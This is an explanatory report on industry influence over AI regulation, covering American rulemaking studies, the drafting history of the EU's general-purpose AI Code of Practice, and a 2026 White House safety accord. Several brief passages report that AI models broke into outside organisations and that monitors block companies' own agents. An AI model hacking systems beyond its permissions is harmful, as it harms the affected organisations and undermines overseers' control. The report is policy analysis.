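Some of that early contact was unavoidable, because the Clean Air Act ties these standards to what the best-controlled plants already achieve, so the EPA has to ask companies about their plants. A weaker final rule is also not necessarily worse. An agency that expects objections may propose a stricter rule than it means to keep, and a company that says a filter costs twice the EPA's estimate may be right. The study is good evidence of unequal access and of which way the rules moved, but showing capture would require judging whether each change harmed the public.

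Companies get another chance to influence a rule when the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews an agency's draft. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Rules changed more when interest groups lobbied, and were more likely to change when only business groups did. Public interest groups had no similar effect when they lobbied alone, but they did so in only a handful of cases, according to The Regulatory Review's *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (2020). Haeder and Yackee argue that changes at this late stage are easier to attribute to lobbying, because the president has already had many chances to influence the draft. But companies may still choose to lobby on rules they expect the White House to change anyway.

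Allies also help commenters influence rules. In the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, Maraam Dwidar reports finding that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of very different organisations. A joint letter from five frontier developers may therefore carry less weight than one that hospitals and universities have also signed. A company with money can look for such co-signatories.

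### Too much information, or too little

Information capture may be one reason businesses succeed in technical rulemaking. Wagner (2010) stresses the volume of information, which gives well-resourced participants an advantage over both other groups and the agency. American courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant comment, so a company that may want to sue later has good reason to file every possible objection. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes very long comments from organised interests that seem to aim at "packing the record" for later litigation. Individuals mostly send mass comments with little new information.

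The company uses its own staff to write this material, but everyone else has to find the time to read it. Suppose a charity's only analyst can check 50 pages a day. A 2,000-page submission would take 40 working days, which is almost all of a 60-day comment period. The charity will probably check only a few pages, so the agency hears no objection to the rest, even if parts of it are wrong.

Complaints that frontier AI companies disclose too little are more common than complaints that they disclose too much. Only one of the 17 experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned information overload, citing the many industry comments on a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST. Nine mentioned information management, meaning that companies share facts selectively or withhold them. Examples included OpenAI's decision to publish less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and companies'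 claims that they did not know about working conditions at their data suppliers. Interviewees also said that companies show officials well-chosen examples of responsible use, which make regulation look less necessary. Hiring more staff to read submissions would help with overload, but those staff would still lack the information that companies withhold.

Tran and colleagues, who found little sign of information capture in public comments on AI, used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, and most other organisations cited about twice as many:

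| Commenter | Citations compared with business, at equal length | Approximate citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 9.6 |

The differences were larger for some kinds of source. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate businesses did, and government documents at more than twice the rate. Trade associations often represent the same companies, so part of the industry's evidence appears in their row of the table. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms may leave the legal argument to their associations.

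Businesses were no more likely than other commenters to cite their own work, and about half of the business comments did so at least once. Among the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Of those 38, 13 were civil society organisations and 10 were businesses. However, 64% of businesses' self-citations were to preprints, which are papers that no journal or conference had yet reviewed, compared with 49% for civil society organisations and 39% for universities.

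That 64% is 75 of only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues present it as a lead for further study. Preprints are also normal in AI research and made up 42% of all the research citations in the comments. Still, when a company cites its own research, officials should check whether anyone independent has reviewed it.

The study makes it unlikely that businesses win over officials by presenting stronger published evidence, but it is much weaker evidence about frontier developers. The 709 business comments came from companies of every kind, so a few dozen from OpenAI, Google and their closest rivals would hardly affect the average. Those companies can also report facts that need no citation and that no university could supply, such as how often Anthropic's monitors block its own agents. In a survey of 115 former EPA regulators that Tran and colleagues cite, respondents valued comments that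 contained data and technical recommendations. A comment that cites nothing could therefore be the most influential in the docket.

Many of the 40 dockets have not led to a regulation, so Tran and colleagues could not test whether the evidence affected the rules. Frontier developers' main advantages also lie outside public comments, in private meetings, unreleased models and confidential data. The EPA study found that the gap between industry and public interest groups was largest in informal contacts.

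Universities are also a less independent counterweight than the table suggests. Ten of the 17 interviewees raised academic capture, in which companies influence researchers who then influence policymakers. Academic labs often lack the computing power to study large models, so they depend on companies for it. Some interviewees thought companies mainly promote researchers who already agree with them, which biases the debate without changing any researcher's opinion.

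### What researchers have found about AI companies

Wei and colleagues sorted industry influence into 15 mechanisms. Their interviewees mentioned agenda-setting most often. Seven mentioned status, meaning that officials defer to people they see as technically expert or socially important. Four mentioned donations and gifts, and none thought companies were using private threats. The interviewers showed people a list of mechanisms before asking which mattered, so the counts partly reflect what was on the list.

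The agenda-setting examples are more useful than the counts. One interviewee said that the attention on text and image generation distracts officials from the use of AI in policing, surveillance and war. Others described companies telling policymakers that the United States must avoid regulation to win an arms race with China. Some experts worried that companies' own published safety commitments, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect set the agenda for regulation. A regulator may borrow a company's framework because it is the only detailed one available, which would give the company a large influence even if the two never met.

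There is plenty of evidence that industry has access to officials. In 2023, 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI had industry clients, and there were 120% more AI lobbyists than a year earlier. That year, 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held were with industry. These figures, which Wei and colleagues cite from campaign groups, show who gets to speak to officials but not what the officials then do.

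Wei and colleagues interviewed no employees of general-purpose model developers, so their sample probably leaned towards suspicion of the companies. Even so, most interviewees did not believe that companies had captured American AI policy. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, when the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were not yet enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI, so the experts were mostly describing a risk.

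Birhane, Angius and colleagues are much more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), where they say that policymakers and the public should treat capture as an emergency. They searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture, grouped into five categories, and found 249 instances. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and companies breaking or stretching existing laws. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16% of the articles, and complaints about red tape in 15%.

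Their method cannot support that conclusion. The researchers collected 25 of the articles themselves and drew the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three global AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles they collected themselves but in only 3% of the Reuters articles, so the choice of articles strongly affects the totals. Two people read each article. At first, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled their differences by discussion. One reader classed a partnership between the French AI developer Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of government, until the team agreed to drop the label.

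The list is also broad enough to include sponsoring a conference, exaggerating what a product can do, and complaining about unfair rules. A company can do all of these without changing a policy, and Carpenter and Moss require a policy change for capture. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. The list is useful as a guide to what an investigator might look for.

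People who worry about capture also disagree about its direction. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects the large developers to support strict safety rules because the cost falls hardest on smaller rivals. It cites the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, named after the smugglers who profited from American bans on alcohol sales and the religious groups that supported the bans because they opposed drinking. On this view, sincere safety advocates give the companies a respectable reason to support rules that protect them from competition. R Street argues that the companies have a motive because competition is strong, with five or six of them having taken turns in the lead and about ten more close behind.

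Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, in which companies make regulation less strict than the law intended or the public interest requires. Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI rules against competitors, and one of them said that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

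If supporting a rule is taken as an attempt to block rivals, and opposing it as an attempt to escape control, no behaviour could count as evidence against capture. Anyone alleging capture therefore has to say in advance which rule would serve the public. The available evidence fits lobbying for weak rules better than lobbying for rules that shield developers from rivals. Interviewees said that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues note that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private. The lower threshold that Anthropic recommends would also be an odd way to burden rivals if it covered more of Anthropic's models than theirs. R Street's theory could still prove right about rules with high fixed costs, such as mandatory outside audits, which large companies can afford more easily.

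### Influence that the companies may deserve

Reiss (2012) argues that "capture" has become an insult that ends discussion, and that close ties between regulators and industry can benefit the public. Companies can help with compliance and warn officials about unintended consequences. Reiss thinks evidence should settle whether a particular relationship does more good than harm.

This argument is strong for frontier AI. Officials should weigh comments by what they contain, and on many questions the developers have most of the relevant facts. The rules would probably be worse if every participant had equal influence over how to measure a model's capabilities. In the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic over pretraining loss, for example, Anthropic had a commercial interest in opposing a limit based on loss alone, but OpenAI's own models showed that Anthropic's objection was right. A regulator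 that dropped the idea because of that evidence would have improved its rule while also doing what a company wanted.

Information from developers can also lead to stricter rules. When developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations, California's expert group responded by proposing faster and broader incident reporting. The developers had supplied much of the evidence for the proposal, though they can still lobby against it.

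If companies influence rules because of what they know, their information should sometimes make rules stricter, and it should matter most on questions of fact. Its effect shouldn't depend much on whether anyone lobbies against them. The American studies fit this only partly. The EPA's changes mostly favoured industry, and White House review changed rules more when business lobbied unopposed. Both may have innocent explanations, since agencies may write strict drafts because they expect objections, and business may lobby alone on technical points that nobody disputes. But expertise probably doesn't explain all of it, because groups had much less influence when Congress was watching.

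The same testimony can also combine expertise and self-interest. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing where a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave "genuinely helpful information" mixed with points that suited the company. Policymakers therefore have to judge each claim separately rather than decide whether to trust the company as a whole. A claim about how a model behaves deserves more deference than one about what the law should permit.

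Companies gain when a discussion blurs the difference between technical questions and questions about how much risk the public should accept. One interviewee compared arguing with AI companies about technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the other side knows the numbers better and can always produce more. Groups without technical staff then drop out, even when the decision is about acceptable risk. People who can test a model should judge whether it helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen, but a developer's opinion on how much help is too much deserves no more weight than a hospital's.

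## Who shaped the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI?

Outsiders can trace companies' influence on a rule more easily when they can compare successive drafts, as they can for the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Act states the duties of companies that provide such models only in broad terms. For example, it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but leaves much open about which risks count and what a proper assessment involves. The Code fills in these details. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code.

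### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, ran the process but did not write the text. It appointed thirteen outside experts as chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. By their own account in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Office chose them for expertise, experience and independence, which included having no financial interests. They led four working groups on transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance.

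Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening plenary on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's account of the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A consultation that month had received 427 submissions. The chairs published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) in November, the second draft on 19 December and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 11 March 2025. Participants sent 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. The final text was due by 2 May but was published on 10 July, about three weeks before the Act's rules on these models took effect.

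Companies that make the models also met the chairs in separate workshops in each drafting round. The first was on 23 October 2024, before there was any draft. In the first draft, the chairs list responses from that workshop among their sources, alongside the consultation. The timing matters because, in the American study of air pollution rules, the imbalance between industry and public interest groups was greatest before the agency had proposed anything. The imbalance was smaller in Brussels because everyone could answer the September consultation.

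### The charge of privileged access

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation based on interviews with insiders and on companies' lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* lists the companies reportedly invited to the provider workshops. Fifteen of them, nearly half, were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Several European developers, such as Mistral AI, were also invited.

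About 350 other organisations, including charities, publishers, small businesses and universities, could take part only in the plenaries and working groups. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool, where other participants could vote for them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten with the most votes. During meetings they could not unmute themselves or write comments, and could respond to speakers only with emojis. The groups' sources said that the AI Office had promised to circulate minutes of the provider workshops but did not. Civil society organisations had long asked for their own workshop, but did not get one until after the third draft, when, according to Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19, only minor changes were still possible.

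Participants outside the industry also found it hard to work together. Many of their groups had one or two people to follow the whole process. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not receive one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked people up afterwards. Maraam Dwidar found that American agencies respond most to coalitions of very different organisations, so the difficulty of working together was probably a real handicap.

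Google saw the imbalance the other way round. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, it complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. It was right about the numbers. If fifteen companies were nearly half of those invited, there were a little over 30 providers among nearly 400 organisations. But the chairs decided what went into the text, and participants did not vote on it, so the chance to explain a problem to the chairs in detail mattered more than attending a crowded plenary.

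The Commission denied the charge. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage through the same channels (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's own account, in which it invites providers to dedicated workshops in addition to the plenary because they are the Code's "main addressees". The providers' role is a better defence than the denial, since they would have to carry out the measures and knew which ones their engineers could manage. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the AI Act had not required the AI Office to include civil society.

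The AI Office could probably have published most of what developers said in these workshops. A company may want secrecy to discuss an unreleased model, but about 30 competitors attended, and few would have revealed a trade secret in front of the others. The need to hear from developers therefore does not explain why the minutes stayed private.

In June 2025, Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati of the think tank The Future Society also alleged that the Commission had given a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version while the chairs were finishing the text in private. Their opinion piece, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), cites no document for this, though Nemitz had worked at the Commission until that year. If they are right, the companies could still object to precise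 wording after everyone else's chance to comment had ended on 30 March.

### The contractors

The AI Office also hired a consortium to help run the process, made up of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. All three had ties to companies that the Code would cover. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help bring its Copilot assistant to French businesses, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, while Wavestone was working for the AI Office. Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera in April 2024. Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft were corporate members of CEPS, which charged such members €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

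According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, the contractors managed stakeholders, prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written input. They did not draft the Code. Summarising was the sensitive task because the thirteen part-time chairs could hardly have read every page of the 1,117 responses to the consultation and the two surveys. A summary could have weakened an objection by leaving out its detail, without anyone lying. Nobody has shown that this happened, but anyone with access to the responses and summaries could check by comparing a sample.

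The campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that they argued the Commission should reject a contractor with a vested commercial interest. The tender barred conflicting interests that might harm the work. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. He wanted to know whether the consortium had declared them and whether the Commission had checked. How the Ombudsman resolved the complaint is unclear, so the conflict of interest remains an allegation, though the business ties behind it are well documented.

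### Discrimination leaves the mandatory list

Comparing successive versions of the Code helps test the claim that companies weakened it. The first draft required signatories to treat six risks as systemic, including large-scale illegal discrimination. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, asked the chairs to broaden this description and objected to the words "large-scale" (CDT, 2024).

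The second draft kept discrimination on the mandatory list and explained that many companies building products on a model may inherit its discriminatory tendencies. The chairs limited the entry to the model's own tendencies and excluded intentional misuse. They also published the considerations behind the list, including whether a risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities and whether a model provider can assess it.

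Google and Microsoft then argued in lobbying papers to EU member states that assessing the risk of discrimination should become optional. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the papers used identical wording, and it concludes that the two competitors coordinated. A shared template from a trade association would also explain the identical wording.

In the third draft, discrimination became one example in a list of other risks that companies might consider, and a company had to act on it only if it judged the risk systemic for its own model. The chairs wrote that they had sharpened the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the deleted risks serious, but thought that other parts of the AI Act and laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation dealt with them better.

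This legal reason has some force. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and much weaker software can also discriminate. The Act also has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications. But this reason does not address the chairs' own point from December. If 500 companies build recruitment tools on one biased model, each has to discover the bias for itself, and only the provider can retrain the model.

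CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) calls the chairs' reading of the law too narrow, because Recital 110 of the Act mentions harmful bias and discrimination. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament also wrote to the Commission to express "great concern". Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not impose duties, so Recital 110 does not settle the dispute.

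The chairs gave no technical reason, such as a lack of reliable tests. In December they had applied the same legal definition and reached the opposite conclusion, and the Act had not changed since. But the AI Office had already noted in the second draft that parts of the risk list might belong in its own guidelines, because systemic risk had to mean the same thing for companies that did not sign the code. So officials were reconsidering the list, though not necessarily whether discrimination belonged on it.

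The final Code kept the change. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it requires companies always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must still look for other systemic risks to fundamental rights, so discrimination can still be covered if a company decides that it qualifies.

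By Carpenter and Moss's standard, two parts of the case for capture are fairly strong. The companies wanted this change, and the text moved towards their position. The third part, that their lobbying caused the change, is unproven because the chairs' legal argument could have led to the same result. The case also assumes that the Act was meant to cover discrimination by the most capable models.

### Checks on other people's datasets

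Companies train models partly on datasets that others have collected. EU law lets them copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not opted out. A company that buys or downloads a dataset may not know whether whoever collected it met those conditions.

Under the first draft, a company would have carried out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing a contract for a dataset. The chairs spelled out the steps in the second draft. The company would ask the supplier for assurances that the data complied with copyright and had been lawfully accessed, and examine whether they were plausible. Without sufficient assurances, particularly for public datasets, it would study the dataset's description and a random sample of its contents. Larger companies would document these assessments. The chairs added that companies did not have to check every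 work.

Sampling of this kind can work. If 2% of the documents in a dataset came from pirated copies, a random sample of 200 would include at least one about 98% of the time. Recognising a pirated copy is harder, because the text of a novel looks the same whoever supplied it, and a company could have raised that technical objection.

Google and Microsoft objected on legal grounds, according to quotes published by Corporate Europe Observatory. They said the copyright measures would make them "demonstrate proof of compliance" and would reverse the burden of proof. That was an overstatement, because the chairs' proposal did not change who has to prove infringement in court. But it would have created records of what a company knew about its data, which a publisher suing the company might have tried to obtain. Copyright was the industry's main concern. The lobby group BusinessEurope called it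 the "make or break" chapter, and one person from an AI governance non-profit said companies had resisted outside evaluation far less.

The third draft reduced due diligence to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" only about whether the crawlers that gathered the data had obeyed robots.txt, a file websites use to tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone. Checking the supplier's website could be enough. *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, a comparison by the law firm Slaughter and May, also describes this as a limit on the earlier commitment. The chairs of the copyright group, Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, introduced their section as a simplified and clearer version of the earlier ones, but did not explain why the sampling had been removed.

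The final text dropped even the question about robots.txt. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) says only that the commitment on crawling does not affect how copyright law applies to material that third parties have scraped. A company that trains on an unlawful dataset can therefore still be liable. But a publisher first has to find out that its books were in the dataset, and the Code does not require the company to check.

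The companies got more on copyright than on discrimination, with less public explanation. Neither step came with a technical reason. COMMUNIA (2024), an association that defends the public domain, also criticized the copyright section. It opposed a different first-draft measure that encouraged developers to make their customers promise to avoid output resembling protected works, and warned that this could block lawful uses such as parody and quotation.

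The chairs did give practical reasons for other changes. The first draft required a company to send the AI Office the same safety report it used for its own decisions. Some respondents warned that company lawyers might then insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. The chairs dropped the requirement in the second draft and asked for the reasoning behind each release decision instead. In the third draft, they asked companies to forecast dangerous capabilities rather than risk levels, because respondents had pointed out that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict.

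These are good examples of what regulators can learn from consultation, since the argument about lawyers depends on knowing how a large company behaves. The chairs do not say who made that argument, so outsiders can judge whether it was sound but not how much of the Code came from the companies.

### What the companies did not get

Independent testing is the clearest case of a provision that survived industry pressure. The first draft required companies to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing a model with systemic risk. By the third draft, they had to obtain an outside assessment, including tests of the model, unless the model could be deemed sufficiently safe. The assessor could have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. Technology companies pushed back, and there was talk of removing the requirement. It stayed in the final version,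 according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

This requirement takes up a developer's time before a release, which is the burden developers mind most. It also gives officials a source of information other than the company's own account. The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also pushes developers to improve their testing in general. Signatories accept that appropriate measures will often mean using at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

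The copyright chapter also became stricter in places after March. Under the third draft, companies would make "reasonable efforts" to keep their crawlers away from piracy sites. In the final version, they commit to excluding sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent infringers. They must also have technical safeguards against models reproducing training material in ways that infringe copyright, instead of the reasonable efforts against memorisation in the third draft.

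| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory risk | Mandatory risk, without intentional misuse | Optional | Not among the four mandatory risks |
| Copyright checks on third-party datasets | Reasonable due diligence before a contract | Assurances, plausibility checks and random samples | Reasonable efforts to learn whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No commitment |
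| Crawling of piracy sites | Reasonable measures to exclude them | Reasonable measures to exclude widely known sites | Reasonable efforts to exclude officially recognised sites | Commitment to exclude officially recognised sites |
| Outside assessment before release | Sufficient independent testing | External assessment, with reports to the AI Office | Required unless the model is deemed sufficiently safe | Still required |

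Corporate Europe Observatory saw a pattern of obligations becoming encouragements between the second and third drafts. The drafts support its two main examples but not its third, that the chairs replaced a ban on infringing uses of a model with reasonable efforts to reduce infringing output. The third draft contains both, although the ban no longer applies to open-source models. The investigation was published in April, before the chairs tightened the measures on piracy and output.

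That also complicates the charge about the final months. If a few American companies did have exclusive access to the text from spring onwards, they lost on piracy sites, output safeguards and outside assessment in that time, and won on datasets. The commitment on piracy sites required little work, though, since officials supply the list, while the dataset check would have required work on every purchase and written records.

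### The power to refuse a signature

The Code's voluntary status gave companies a bargaining tool they lack with ordinary legislation. Meta called the second draft a threat to AI innovation in the EU, and its chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Google cast doubt on its participation. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, and that the drafters therefore wanted to concede just enough to get them.

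The threat not to sign should have been weak, because a company that refuses must still obey the Act and show by some other method that it does. On its current page about the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Nemitz and Oueslati add that the Commission could have given the Code general validity without any signatures, which would have made it the official yardstick for everyone. In their view, the companies had leverage because some people in the EU treated American signatures as the measure of success.

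The companies also had the support of the US government. The American mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter against the Code in April 2025, and the Trump administration had threatened tariffs over European digital rules. The Commission had its own reasons to be lenient. It wanted to make Europe more competitive, and its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had promised in February that the Code would not create "any extra burden". All these pressures favored a weaker Code, so a weaker provision in the March draft cannot be attributed to the companies' lobbying alone.

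As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer is on the list. About half of the listed companies are smaller firms that do not build frontier models, so the safety chapter is irrelevant to them.

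Meta's refusal suggests that concessions did not persuade every developer to sign. Meta had announced its position in February 2025, before the third draft removed two of the provisions the industry disliked most, and did not change it afterwards. xAI's partial signature fits the view that copyright was a harder issue for developers than safety, though xAI also rejected the transparency chapter.

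### The taskforce that applies the Code

Signing also gave companies a new way to communicate with the regulator. In January 2026 the signatories and the AI Office set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to make companies apply the Code consistently. Its members come from the companies that signed, and the Commission publishes the members' names and the rules of procedure. Authors, publishers and civil society groups can't sign the Code because it is for model providers.

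A body like this is useful when a text contains many phrases such as "appropriate and proportionate". Companies need to know what the AI Office means by them, and officials need to know where the measures cause trouble. But the answers companies get can matter as much as the drafting did, and the people the Code is meant to protect are not there to hear them.

Published accounts of the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, show how much the public learns about its discussions. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), a summary from a civil society project on digital policy, lists three substantive topics. The AI Office explained how data on the use of released models can improve risk assessments, went through the companies' duty to tell rightsholders about their web crawlers, and discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which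 some companies include in their safety frameworks in case a competitor releases a dangerous model first.

The AI Office told the companies to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This may be one of the most important interpretations of the Code, because any company in a race can say that a rival is being reckless. CADE's two accounts describe the clauses differently. In the first, a company might respond to a rival by advancing its models' capabilities, while in *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, it might change its safety approach. Two weeks before the AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models, neither account named a company that had such a clause or reported what any company said about it.

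## What happens when a government sets standards by agreement with a few companies?

The EU published three drafts of its code before companies signed it, whereas the American agreement came out of a White House lunch. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that nearly two dozen technology executives met President Trump there for almost two hours on 29 September 2026. Six of them then joined him in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (SpaceX in later White House statements) and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined an earlier round of White House pledges in 2023, did not sign.

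### One page, four layers

Under the accord, a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, with particular attention to cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. It also commits to ensuring that its models do not hack into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator both check that these controls work. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

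Infosecurity Magazine connects the accord's passage about hacking to incidents three signatories disclosed over the summer. Most of the rest of the accord describes what the companies already did. AI Central, an opinion newsletter hostile to the accord, points out that every frontier developer already runs safety teams, commissions outside evaluations and has some board oversight.

The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* compares the arrangement with the controls and independent testing that banks and public companies routinely use, but the accord is less strict. An accountant who audits a public company applies standards that the company did not write, and can lose the right to practise over a bad audit. The accord does not specify who may act as auditor or what the auditor must test, and it has no penalties, supervising agency or government certification.

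Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals can police each other to some extent, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they argued in public over pretraining loss. But the accord gives no company the right to inspect another's models, so each can react only to what the others publish.

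### Who writes the minimum standards?

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The dates come from Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, which also notes that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish their work:

| Layer | Date | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
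| Internal controls | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | What the standards must contain |
| Internal team | Formed by 31 December 2026 | Its size and powers |
| External auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what the auditor tests and when it reports |
| Independent board committee | Companies "aim" for a meeting by 31 January 2027 | Whether anyone outside the company sees its conclusions |

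The companies are writing the minimum standards themselves. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement in which the signatories commit to "having in place minimum internal standards". The White House named no government drafter. The word "internal" suggests that each company may write its own standards, though the signatories could use their regular meetings to agree on a common text. A common text would be easier to compare with what each company does, but if all six have to accept it, it can be only as strict as the least willing company allows.

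The task force does have to consult more widely for a different document, a report on the risks and opportunities of AI that it has 120 days to produce. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, quotes the president's list of groups the task force should hear from: consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, critical infrastructure providers and AI companies. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, adds that the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's council of science advisers and will engage with frontier developers "throughout its work".

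The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from Trump's announcement of the task force on 4 October, or on 12 February if they run from its first meeting on 15 October. Either way, the companies' minimum standards have to be in place first. The task force could pass on what consumers and religious groups tell it before then, but nothing obliges the companies to wait for that input.

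Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that in October the task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The accord gives the task force no sanction to enforce this.

Outsiders had already complained about secrecy. In August the leading companies met officials at the White House to clear up confusion over the rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy that the rulebook was not public. In September a group of organisations asked the White House to release its framework for reviewing frontier models, saying Congress needed it to write legislation (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Secrecy can also favour large companies, because those that attended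 the meeting can start preparing while the others guess what the rules require.

### The argument that safety rules protect incumbents

The R Street Institute worries that strict safety rules burden smaller rivals most, an example of what economists call raising rivals' costs. The effect is strongest when compliance costs large and small companies roughly the same amount.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that Congress legally required the accord's four layers and that complying cost $20 million a year: $14 million for an internal team of 40, $4 million for the audit, and $2 million for the board committee and paperwork. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. If both had profits of 15% of revenue before the law, the large developer's profit would fall from $1.5 billion to $1.48 billion, and the small developer's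 $15 million profit would become a $5 million loss.

The small developer's closure would not necessarily make the law profitable for the large one. If five equally large developers shared its customers, each would gain $20 million in sales. If half of that were profit, each would gain $10 million, less than the $20 million it spends on compliance. Three such rivals would have to close before the large developers came out ahead. But a company that already has the team, the auditor and the committee pays nothing extra, so it gains as soon as one rival closes. AI Central's observation that the signatories already do all this therefore matters more than the size of the compliance cost.

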